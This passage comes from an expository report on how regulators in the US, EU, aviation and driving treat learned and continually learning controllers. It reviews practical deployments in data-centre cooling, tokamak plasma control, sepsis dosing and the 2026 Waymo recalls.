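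The choice of learner affects what a manufacturer can put in the plan. Suppose an insulin pump has a dynamics model with one adjustable number, which describes how strongly the patient responds to insulin. The manufacturer can state the number's allowed range, how the pump estimates it, and what the pump does if the estimate leaves that range. If the pump has a neural-network policy instead, retraining changes thousands of weights together, and nobody can say in advance what each change will do. The manufacturer can then specify only the data, the training procedure and the tests that every new version must pass.

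A large neural-network model would be just as hard to describe, so the advantage applies to small models with meaningful parameters. A filter that caps the dose would limit the harm from a bad update to either learner. If the manufacturer expects to change the cap, the plan should include that too.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, takes a similar approach to the systems it classes as high-risk. Article 43 requires a new assessment after any substantial modification. If a system continues to learn after release, a change does not count as substantial if the provider, usually the manufacturer, specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

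Article 15 also requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. This risk is a particular concern in reinforcement learning because an agent's actions determine what data it collects.

These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national assessment arrangements were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and on 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

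The amendment gives manufacturers a reason not to change existing systems. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same model. The article that grants the exemption does not define a significant change, so it is unclear whether retraining the same network on new data would end the exemption.

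The amendment also changes the definition of a safety component, which affects how designers might divide a system. A component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI used only for aspects of performance unrelated to safety does not qualify.

A learned safety filter clearly meets this definition. A filter with entirely hand-written rules may not count as AI under the Act, although other product-safety laws can still apply to it. It is less clear whether the learner behind the filter meets the definition. If the filter blocks every dangerous action, the manufacturer could argue that the learner only improves performance. That argument depends on the filter's assumptions being correct. If a car whose filter assumes a dry road drives in the rain, a mistake by the learner can cause a collision.

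The amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's main requirements and requires the European Commission to add equivalent ones to the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation, which applies from January 2027, already requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It also requires the control system of a self-evolving machine to keep the machine within its defined task and space of movement. A safety filter is an obvious way to meet the latter requirement, and a fixed filter would avoid the outside assessment required for components that evolve.

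Assessment bodies have to state which types of AI they are competent to assess, and the amendment's list of codes for this is the closest it comes to distinguishing kinds of learner. One code covers "AI systems that learn from their environment" and another covers systems based on search and optimisation. A model-based planner might need an assessor with both codes, while a model-free policy might need one with only the learning code. This would affect who assesses the system, but not the requirements it has to meet.

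### Learned and learning systems in aviation

In its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a system "learned" if it stays fixed in operation and "learning" if it continues to change. The roadmap is a plan rather than a regulation.

The designer of a learned system can train a new version on data collected in service, but each version needs its own safety assurance, which limits how often the designer can update the system. Before the first approval, the designer also has to consider the range of conditions the system will meet over its lifetime.

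Nobody can approve every version of a learning system, so its designer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA treats this as a research topic and says it may require new regulations, for example on continuous monitoring or repeated certification. *Static vs. Dynamic*, an aviation newsletter by flyingforaliving, reports that the FAA expects this work to remain in a discovery phase for more than three years.

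Under the FAA's distinction, both model-based and model-free methods can be either learned or learning systems. DreamerV3 would be a learned system if its designers froze it before release, and a learning system if it kept training in flight. A policy with rapid motor adaptation has fixed weights and updates only its estimate of current conditions, so it would probably count as learned. So would a planner that updates one number in a fixed formula.

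The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has only recently turned to reinforcement learning. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* reported that the agency's first guidance covered only models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and are frozen before use. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications to bring the AI Act's requirements into aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes this as the first step of the rulemaking. EASA left reinforcement learning for a later stage.

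EASA (2026) then published a draft concept paper that does cover reinforcement learning, as well as operations with no person present. The comment period closed on 12 August 2026. Concept papers are not binding, so this one does not give manufacturers a settled route to approval.

*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a personal essay on the paper's opening chapters, reports that EASA wants designers to declare the conditions that a system can handle. EASA also proposes an independent oversight system for some operations without direct human supervision. A safety filter could provide part of this oversight, but the oversight would also have to include detecting when the aircraft had left its declared conditions.

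Manufacturers still have to work out how to meet EASA's objectives. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines specify the tools and methods to use.

### Automated driving

Rules for road vehicles mainly cover how the vehicle behaves and how the manufacturer manages safety. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, applies to systems that keep a car in its lane without constant driver supervision. Authorities test the car in situations such as another vehicle cutting in, and they audit the manufacturer's safety analysis. The regulation does not prescribe how the software chooses its actions.

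UN Regulation 156 requires a vehicle manufacturer to check whether a software update affects anything that an authority has approved and, if so, to get the approval extended before installing it. This would make it difficult for each car to learn separately, because every car would soon be running software that no authority had examined.

The United States does not require federal approval of driving software before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, and the federal regulator can investigate defects and order recalls. Some states add conditions, such as California's permits for testing and deployment. An American manufacturer can therefore often update its software sooner, but has more responsibility for deciding whether an update is safe.

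The AI Act applies to road vehicles and aircraft mainly through sector-specific rules. The table summarises what each set of rules would probably require of a learned model, a learned policy and a safety filter. These are inferences from the rules' general requirements for software.

| Rules | Learned model | Learned policy | Safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | limits on refitting and tests for each refit | a retraining procedure and tests for each version | the same treatment for any planned change to its limits |
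| EU AI Act, if high-risk | documentation, data quality, accuracy and robustness | the same | the same if learned, and possibly nothing if written by hand |
| FAA roadmap | assurance of each installed version | the same | conventional software assurance if not learned |
| UN driving rules | evidence as part of the whole vehicle | the same | the same |

### When approval takes longer than the drift allows

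In a hypothetical chemical plant, the response to controls drifts by 1 per cent a week from its starting value as a catalyst ages. The controller is safe as long as the plant stays within 10 per cent of the conditions the controller was trained for, and approval of a new version takes 26 weeks.

The original controller goes out of tolerance after 10 weeks. If engineers retrain it on today's data, they can install the new version only after 26 weeks, when the plant has drifted by 26 per cent and the new version is already unsafe. Submitting versions more often does not help, because each one is still 26 weeks out of date when they install it.

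If the drift per week is $d$, approval takes $L$ weeks, engineers install a new version every $I$ weeks and the tolerance is $m$, retraining can keep up only if

$$d\,(L + I) \le m$$

Here, approval time and the interval between versions must total no more than 10 weeks. The FDA's 90-day goal for deciding on its most common type of device application already exceeds that limit.

When an update takes months to approve, learning from less data hardly affects how soon the correction arrives. If one agent adapted in minutes, like the scale-model car described earlier, and another needed a week of data, but both updates then waited 26 weeks for approval, the first correction would arrive only about a week sooner. Sample efficiency still reduces the risk of collecting the data.

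Engineers could instead train a controller for the future conditions they expect. A controller designed for a drift of 36 per cent would be suitable from week 26, when it entered service, until week 46. But if the plant drifted by 1.5 per cent a week, it would pass the controller's limit of 46 per cent before week 31, so the controller would be safe for less than five weeks. Engineers would also have to test it in simulation, under conditions the plant had never reached.

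The more robust solution is to get approval for a range of conditions and let the controller adapt within it. Suppose the controller takes an estimate of the drift as an input, and assessors have approved it for any drift up to 40 per cent. If the plant drifts by 1 per cent a week, and the estimate is updated weekly to within 3 per cent, the estimate is never more than 4 per cent out. The plant reaches the end of the approved range after 40 weeks, so if approval takes 26 weeks, the manufacturer has to apply for a wider range by week 14.

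Both model-based and model-free learners can work this way, with the estimate going into a planner's model or, as in rapid motor adaptation, into a policy. The approval has to cover the estimator too, because a large error in its estimate could make a correct controller unsafe. The safety filter needs the same estimate or a margin wide enough for the whole range of conditions. The system also needs a safe response, such as reducing output, when the drift approaches the limit.

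A predetermined change control plan could also make retraining fast enough. If the plan let the manufacturer install a new version after three weeks of its own tests, and the manufacturer installed one every four weeks, the error would never exceed 7 per cent. But neither a plan nor an approved range would cover a kind of change the designers had not foreseen, such as a valve that sticks.

### What assessors can check

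Aviation engineers normally derive detailed software requirements from the requirements for the whole aircraft, and assessors can trace each one back to its source. The FAA says nobody can do this for the thousands of weights in a trained neural network, because they don't correspond to particular requirements. Assessors also normally examine how each component might fail, but some faulty behaviour in a learned system may be impossible to identify in advance. The FAA suggests extensive stress testing of the component, the system and the aircraft.

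Assessors can test a dynamics model's predictions as well as the controller's actions. If the model is a physical formula, they can also check whether its parameters are plausible. They cannot do this with the latent states of DreamerV3, which are no easier to trace to requirements than the weights of a policy.

Assessors would also have to certify the model and, in a planner, the search that uses it. They would have to check that the search always finishes in time and does not exploit errors in the model. The Pong experiments by Lu and colleagues are also a reason to test the model with a policy other than the agent's own.

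A frozen policy is simpler to control because every machine runs the same version and engineers can reproduce a test result by repeating the inputs. Explaining why the policy chose a particular action is harder, so assessors have to rely heavily on tests.

Test results alone may not be enough to show that the most dangerous failures are sufficiently rare. For large passenger aircraft, regulators expect a catastrophic failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this with 95 per cent confidence from tests alone, engineers would need about three billion hours without such a failure. Ten thousand simulators running 100 times faster than real time could complete those hours in 125 days, but the result would apply to real flights only if the simulators modelled extremely rare events accurately.

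Designers therefore combine tests with other evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outlined one for a system that continues to learn. Its designers would have to show that:

1. the current configuration is safe;
2. when the system changes its behaviour in response to rewards, it introduces no new hazards;
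3. if it cannot change safely, it can move safely to a fail-safe state;
4. that state is itself safe.

The second claim is probably the hardest to support, and freezing the policy removes the need for it during operation. If the system adapts only within an approved range, designers can test that range in advance. A safety filter with a reliable backup controller could supply evidence for the last two claims. Bragg and Habli give only the structure of the argument and do not say what evidence would be enough.

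They also recommend monitoring for early warning signs, since accident statistics come too late to prevent the first accident. The change detectors described earlier could provide such warnings for both model-based and model-free learners.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS, an existing method for assuring machine learning, to reinforcement learning. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, builds a safety argument iteratively, and the paper demonstrates it on a wheeled vehicle that has to reach a goal without a collision. The paper shows how designers could organise their evidence, but not whether a regulator would accept it.

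Safety filters are better established in engineering standards. The ASTM International standard F3269 covers aircraft functions that are too complex to assure by conventional means. Under it, a simpler monitor checks the complex function and switches to a trusted backup if the aircraft approaches a limit. Assessors can then focus much of their effort on the monitor and backup, but they also need to examine the monitor's assumptions, as the earlier results on wrong friction estimates show.

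ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, may be the closest example of an accepted system. The FAA reports that ACAS X replaced hand-designed scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning. Its engineers described encounters between aircraft as a Markov decision process, solved it by planning before deployment, and stored the results in a table. The method is model-based, but the values in the table are fixed, and the system on the aircraft does not learn. Regulators' acceptance of ACAS X therefore supports planning with an explicit model before release, but not letting an agent update its model in flight.

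Designers may find it easier to get permission for a system that only gives advice. Assurance Platform's *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a teaching case, describes a frozen policy that recommends instructions for aircraft, which a human controller decides whether to issue. The system also displays its value estimate as a sign of confidence. This could be misleading because a value estimate predicts reward, not the chance of being wrong.

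### Trials on people and machinery

Regulators usually want early experience to come from uses where mistakes do little harm. The FAA proposes starting with experimental aircraft and small drones, and with functions whose failure would have only minor effects. EASA's 2025 proposal is also meant to encourage "controlled experimentation" in lower-risk areas, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

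Before a US manufacturer tests an investigational device on people, it generally needs approval from an ethics board and the patients' informed consent. The AI Act also generally requires informed consent when providers test high-risk systems on people in real-world conditions. Either set of rules would make it difficult to justify an agent that tries treatments mainly to learn their effects.

US federal rules require employers at plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals to assess how a change in technology or procedures would affect safety before they make it. Retraining a controller could count as such a change. Even where the law permits experiments, a plant manager may allow only small test signals within normal operating limits, because an unplanned shutdown is expensive.

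These restrictions rule out many forms of learning from scratch on the real machine, with or without a model. They are easier to satisfy with a policy trained in a simulator, or a model with only a few unknown parameters, such as the braking car's formula.

Shadow operation avoids experiments by running a system alongside the existing controller without letting it act. According to mefby, EASA's draft concept paper allows this as a way to gather real-world data. Shadow operation tests a model better than it tests a policy. When a human driver brakes, engineers can check whether the model predicted the stopping distance correctly. If the policy would have braked ten metres later, they can see that it disagreed with the driver, but they need a model or a simulator to estimate what would have happened. Shadow operation also cannot test a model's predictions about actions the driver never takes.

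### Who is responsible for what the system learns

The FAA holds the people who design and maintain an AI system accountable for it, unless the law assigns that responsibility to someone else. This gives manufacturers a reason to limit what the system can learn, because they remain responsible for behaviour they may never have seen in testing.

Responsibility can also move to the operator. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's legal duties. A hospital that retrained a controller on its own patients might therefore have to arrange a new assessment. The European Union's 2026 amendment requires the original provider to supply the new one with documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. If the hospital used only adaptation covered by the manufacturer's original assessment, responsibility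 would be more likely to stay with the manufacturer.

Freezing a system does not remove the manufacturer's liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, says courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. A manufacturer can also be liable if it controlled the software and failed to provide an update needed for safety, so it can face claims over an outdated frozen controller as well as over a harmful update.

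The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how a self-driving car drives. It protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences committed while the car is driving itself. The company therefore has a strong interest in being able to show what its software did and why.

A model-based system can record its predictions as well as its actions, so investigators can look for the prediction that was wrong. With a model-free policy, they may have to rerun the recorded inputs and test small variations to find out what caused the action. Detailed records can also help people suing the manufacturer, for example by showing that a car's predictions had been wrong for weeks before an accident.

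## What has been chosen in practice

Engineers and doctors have built learning systems for work in which mistakes are expensive or dangerous. Public records of such systems exist in four fields: cooling for data centres and large buildings, control of fusion plasma, drug dosing in intensive care, and automated driving. In each field, the choice of method depended on what the system had to learn, where it could safely get data, what changed during use, and how its operators enforced limits.

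### A data-centre model learned in three hours

Servers can fail if they get too hot, but cooling them more than necessary wastes power and water. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, gave a model-based agent control of the fans and water valves on one large server floor. The agent learned a linear model of the floor:

$$x_t = \sum_{k=1}^{5} A_k x_{t-k} + \sum_{k=1}^{5} B_k u_{t-k} + C\,d_{t-1}$$

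Here $x$ contains the measured air temperatures and pressures, $u$ the fan and valve commands, and $d$ the conditions outside the agent's control, such as the servers' power use. A step lasts 30 seconds, so each prediction uses data from the last two and a half minutes. The designers also built the floor's layout into the model, so that each sensor's predicted reading depends only on nearby equipment and cooling units in similar positions share parameters.

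The agent started with a model that predicted no change. For three hours it moved every fan and valve by small random amounts, within ranges that had been safe in the past. Lazic and colleagues then compared the resulting model with two others, using each to control the floor for about a day. The costs are in arbitrary units and cover only periods when temperature and pressure were close to target.

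| Data used to fit the model | Average cost |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random commands | 110.2 |
| 1 week of records from the existing controllers | 117.9 |
| 3 hours of commands that looked best at the time | 140.4 |

The week of records contained 56 times as much data but produced a worse model. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that the records contained little information about what the fans and valves could do. The ranking was the same at high and low server loads and with warmer and cooler water, so differences in those conditions do not explain it.

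The agent used its model for model predictive control, replanning every 30 seconds. Lazic and colleagues estimated that this could cut the floor's cooling costs by about 9 per cent, though they compared single days of the new method with one week of the old. The old controllers were cheaper when the load was light and the water was cool.

The agent could not exceed its limits on fan speed and valve position. Temperature was only a target in the planner's cost function, so the optimisation did not strictly prevent overheating. The agent kept updating its model when a prediction was unusually wrong, but Lazic and colleagues did not study long-term drift, which they thought might require new exploration.

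### Later cooling trials

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, took a different approach in two live trials, one on a university campus and one in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Their agent learned value functions from the buildings' records. Every five minutes it considered 100,000 possible settings and predicted the energy each would use, along with the highest or lowest reading that each restricted sensor would reach. It discarded any setting for which

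$$\mu + \alpha\sigma > u$$

where $\mu$ is the predicted reading, $\sigma$ is the disagreement within an ensemble of networks, $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution and $u$ is the limit. It usually chose the remaining setting with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty.

This agent is model-free in the sense used here because it predicts totals and extremes but not the next state. Like a planner, it still checks the predicted consequences of an action before taking it. Luo and colleagues preferred reinforcement learning to model predictive control partly because it did not require a detailed physical model of each building. This reason applies less to Lazic and colleagues' planner, which learned its model from data.

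The agent and the building's usual controller alternated daily so that both faced similar weather. The agent used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. Luo and colleagues could guarantee that commands would stay within limits, but not that future sensor readings would. They tolerated small violations and sometimes adjusted the system by hand. The building's own management software also checked each command and could change it, much like a safety filter.

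Each day the agent retrained on all the data collected so far. It could respond to changes in weather and demand that its sensors measured. A worn pump would be harder to adapt to, because after a year the latest month would make up only about a twelfth of the training data.

These trials do not amount to widespread adoption. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts them as two field experiments, and does not treat Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. However, Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or DeepMind, describe their core algorithm as similar to the one that cooled Google's data centres. This supports the claim that Google used reinforcement learning for cooling, but does not show whether it still does.

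The most substantial later result may be that of Zhan and colleagues, who reported in 2025 that a policy trained on past records had saved energy in a production data centre. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) puts the savings at 14 to 21 per cent. But *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the development of algorithms. Trust is one obstacle to deployment. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) argues that operators of large supercomputers would be reluctant to rely on an optimiser they cannot inspect, and recommends combining learning with physical models and explicit safety checks.

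### Plasma control in a tokamak

In a tokamak, tall, narrow plasmas perform well but are unstable, so the controller must constantly adjust the magnetic coils to hold them in position. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported that a model-free policy had done this on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. The policy read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 coils 10,000 times a second.

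At that speed, each decision can take at most a tenth of a millisecond. A small policy network can respond in that time, but a planner that needs 36 rounds of prediction in a row, like the one Evers and colleagues built, would have less than 3 microseconds for each round.

Degrave and colleagues trained the policy entirely in a simulator based on the physics of plasma and magnetic fields. Exploring on the real machine would have meant repeatedly losing control of the plasma. They varied uncertain properties of the plasma during training, and used penalties and early termination to keep the policy away from coil limits and from conditions that the simulator represented poorly. Avoiding the poorly represented conditions addresses the main weakness of training in a simulator, but it depends on engineers knowing where the simulator is wrong.

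On the real machine, a conventional controller formed the plasma and then handed over to the learned policy, which did not change during the experiment. The policy produced several plasma shapes, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. Each experiment on TCV lasts only a few seconds, so engineers could examine the result and retrain the policy before the next one. The results are good evidence that a policy can transfer from a simulator to a fast, unstable machine, but much weaker evidence that it can operate continuously for months.

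In 2023 Brendan Tracey and colleagues improved the method, reducing errors in the plasma's shape by up to 65 per cent and cutting the training time for new tasks to a third or less. Faster training matters if engineers have to retrain whenever the machine or the goal changes.

In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues described a controller for a different plasma problem, tearing instabilities, which disturb the magnetic field and can end the plasma abruptly. They trained a neural network on past experiments at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, to predict the plasma's pressure and the risk of tearing. They then trained a policy inside that model. In experiments on DIII-D, the policy adjusted the plasma's heating and shape to keep the predicted risk low while maintaining high pressure.

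The two projects probably chose different methods more because of the available simulators than because of a general preference for either method. The physics of plasma shape is understood well enough to simulate. Tearing is harder to predict quickly from equations, but years of experiments had produced data on it. Both policies were fast, fixed networks by the time they ran on the machine.

Researchers are now preparing for larger machines, on which a loss of control could do far more damage. In October 2025, DeepMind and Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced they would work together on simulation and control for SPARC, a tokamak then under construction. Results from TCV and DIII-D cannot show how often a learned controller would fail in a power plant.

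### Drug dosing in intensive care

Doctors cannot give patients random doses to see what works, and no simulator of a critically ill patient is as good as those for plasma shape. Researchers have therefore relied mainly on hospital records. The best-known example concerns sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors treat partly with fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure.

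In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, which recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses every four hours. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and counted how often each combination of doses led from one group to another. They then used these counts to compute the policy with the best expected survival. The AI Clinician is therefore a model-based system of the simplest kind, although people often cite it as an example of learning a policy from records.

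Its training records covered about 17,000 admissions with up to 18 decisions each, or at most about 300,000 transitions. There were 18,750 pairs of condition and dose, so each pair had at most about 16 transitions on average. Unusual doses had far fewer, so the records cover them poorly.

Komorowski and colleagues also tested the policy on a separate set of records from other hospitals. They reported that its estimated value was higher than that of the doctors' own decisions, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations. The estimate relied on importance sampling, which gives each patient's outcome the weight

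$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\mu$ is an estimate of how doctors chose doses. If the new policy always recommends a single dose, a patient's weight falls to zero as soon as the doctor gives a different one. Suppose there are 10,000 patients with 18 decisions each, and doctors agree with the policy 80 per cent of the time, independently at each decision. Only about 180 patients would count. At 50 per cent agreement, the expected number is 0.04. Designers can soften the policy so that more patients count, but a few of them may still dominate the result.

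Omer Gottesman and colleagues made this point in their 2019 guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care. They also asked whether the records included everything that influenced the doctors. A doctor may give a large dose because a patient looks worse than the recorded numbers suggest. If that patient dies, the model can wrongly learn that the dose was harmful. The pattern in mortality has the same problem, since doctors and the policy may agree most often on patients who are easy to treat. More records of the same kind would not remove this bias.

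The AI Clinician's training data came from a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012, and treatment has changed since. A retrained model would learn from newer decisions, but doctors who followed its advice would change the data used to train the next version.

Later researchers have addressed some of these concerns. In 2022 Paul Festor and colleagues defined four hazardous situations, such as withholding vasopressors from a patient with very low blood pressure, and retrained the AI Clinician with a reward that discouraged unsafe doses. The new version was safer on past records. In 2025 Alexandre Kalimouttou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor. In records from other hospitals, patients whose treatment matched the rule were less likely to die. This association does not show whether patients would do better if doctors followed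 the rule.

In 2023 Guangyu Wang and colleagues reported a prospective test outside intensive care, in which 16 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes received insulin doses from a model-based system. The patients' average blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, but there was no control group, and patients in hospital often improve anyway. Showing that a learned dosing policy saves lives in intensive care would require a randomised trial there, and none of these studies was one.

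### Generated worlds for automated driving

Self-driving car companies have far more data than hospitals, but their older simulators make limited use of it. In a replay simulator, the other vehicles follow the paths recorded on a past journey, whatever the car under test does. If new software changes lanes a second earlier than the original driver did, the traffic does not react, so the test is no longer realistic.

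Baidu, which runs robotaxis in 28 cities, has built a generated world called Apollo World. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reports that Apollo World is meant to let the driving software complete whole journeys among road users that respond to its driving. Baidu's chief research architect, Wang Liang, describes Apollo World's role as that of an examiner. Used this way, it is a simulator, so the software under test could be model-based or model-free.

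Baidu says each new version of its software currently needs more than 700,000 kilometres of road tests with a human safety operator, without a dangerous situation, before it carries passengers. If dangerous situations occur independently, 700,000 kilometres without one gives 95 per cent confidence only that they happen less than about once in 233,000 kilometres. At that rate, a fleet could meet about a thousand of them in 240 million kilometres, the distance Baidu's fleet has driven without a human driver.

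Developers also train driving policies in generated worlds. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese technology column, describes World Engine, a research system from the University of Hong Kong, Huawei and Tsinghua University. World Engine finds dangerous moments in driving logs, rebuilds them as interactive scenes and generates variations, such as different traffic around the car. The driving policy then trains on these scenes with reinforcement learning.

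Training in a generated world is a promising way to address the scarcity of dangerous data, but the policy can exploit errors in that world. If simulated drivers always give way, a car can learn to cut in and still pass every test. Baidu's and World Engine's developers therefore need to check how their simulated road users behave when a new policy is in control, which is when the Pong models failed.

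### The Waymo recalls of 2026

Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, filed two recalls with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in the spring and early summer of 2026 over conditions familiar to human drivers.

The first began on 20 April, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, covers 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its weather restrictions to keep cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report, and NHTSA asked for an amended report describing it.

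The second recall concerned closed work zones on freeways. One car on 11 April and five more on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added mitigations. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), as amended in July, covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, and every car capable of driverless operation had it by 29 June. The update improved recognition of work zones, raised their priority relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one.

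The problem continued after the update. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo then suspended freeway service everywhere. Potter explains in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state wants proof that the cars can reliably handle work zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction. Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over the closed-lane problem, but has no final remedy yet. A separate recall of the same fleet, over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals, already had a software fix.

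None of this is evidence for or against model-based or model-free learning. Waymo's reports on the two earlier recalls leave the section on causes blank and do not describe how the software learns. In the flood, the car detected the water but made the wrong decision, and a hand-written rule, a learned policy or a planner with a poor model could have caused that. For the work zones, Waymo named two possible faults: the car did not recognise the zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding something else. A better dynamics model would not fix the first fault.

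The recalls show how long it can take to correct a system. Waymo could restrict its cars on the day of the flood, but the software update for work zones came four weeks after the Bay Area incidents. Fixing one fault can also create another. The Chinese column cites research by Shuo Feng of Tsinghua University and colleagues in Michigan, who found that safety training can improve a driving system in some situations and make it worse in others.

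### Comparing the four fields

The table sets the main examples side by side.

| System | What it learned | Source of data | Main limits | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server-floor cooling | linear dynamics model | three hours of random commands | fixed ranges for commands | updates after large errors |
| Building cooling | value functions | building records and live operation | predicted sensor limits and the building's own checks | daily retraining |
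| Plasma shape | policy | physics simulator | penalties in training | none during an experiment |
| Sepsis dosing | transition table and policy | hospital records | choice of doses in the records | not used to treat patients in the study |
| Waymo's cars | not stated in the recall reports | not stated in the recall reports | restrictions on where and when cars drive | software updates by the company |

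The choice of method seems to have depended on where experience could be gathered most safely and how much time there was for each decision. A server floor warms slowly enough to allow hours of small experiments and 30 seconds of planning. A plasma allows neither, but engineers could simulate it. In intensive care there was no safe way to experiment and no adequate simulator, so researchers used patient records, and their results remain the hardest to trust. The racing drone Swift, which also had little time for each decision, used a fast policy trained in a simulator that was corrected with a little real flight data.

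The two cooling systems were also the only ones in the table that clearly kept learning during operation. Their mistakes usually waste energy or reduce comfort before they endanger anyone, and separate software limited the commands the learner could send. Where a mistake could immediately cause serious harm, engineers froze the policy before deployment or left the decision to people.

These cases don't show which approach is safer, because nobody ran a model-based and a model-free agent on the same machine through the same change. The cooling trials compared learning-based controllers with older ones, so any better optimisation method might also have produced some of the savings. For example, the server-floor planner coordinated all the cooling units, while the old controllers worked separately.

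Developers also choose which projects to publish. Suppose 20 companies test cooling systems that save nothing on average, and their measured savings typically vary by 5 percentage points because of weather and other chance effects. The best result would be a saving of about 9 per cent, and it would be the most likely to be published. Luo and colleagues reduced this kind of error by alternating controllers each day, but readers still cannot know how many other trials went unpublished.

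Failures are more likely to become public in driving than in building control. US law requires companies to report safety defects, so Waymo's failures are public, while a building manager who switches off a disappointing controller does not have to tell anyone. The longer list of known failures in driving is therefore not evidence that its methods are worse.
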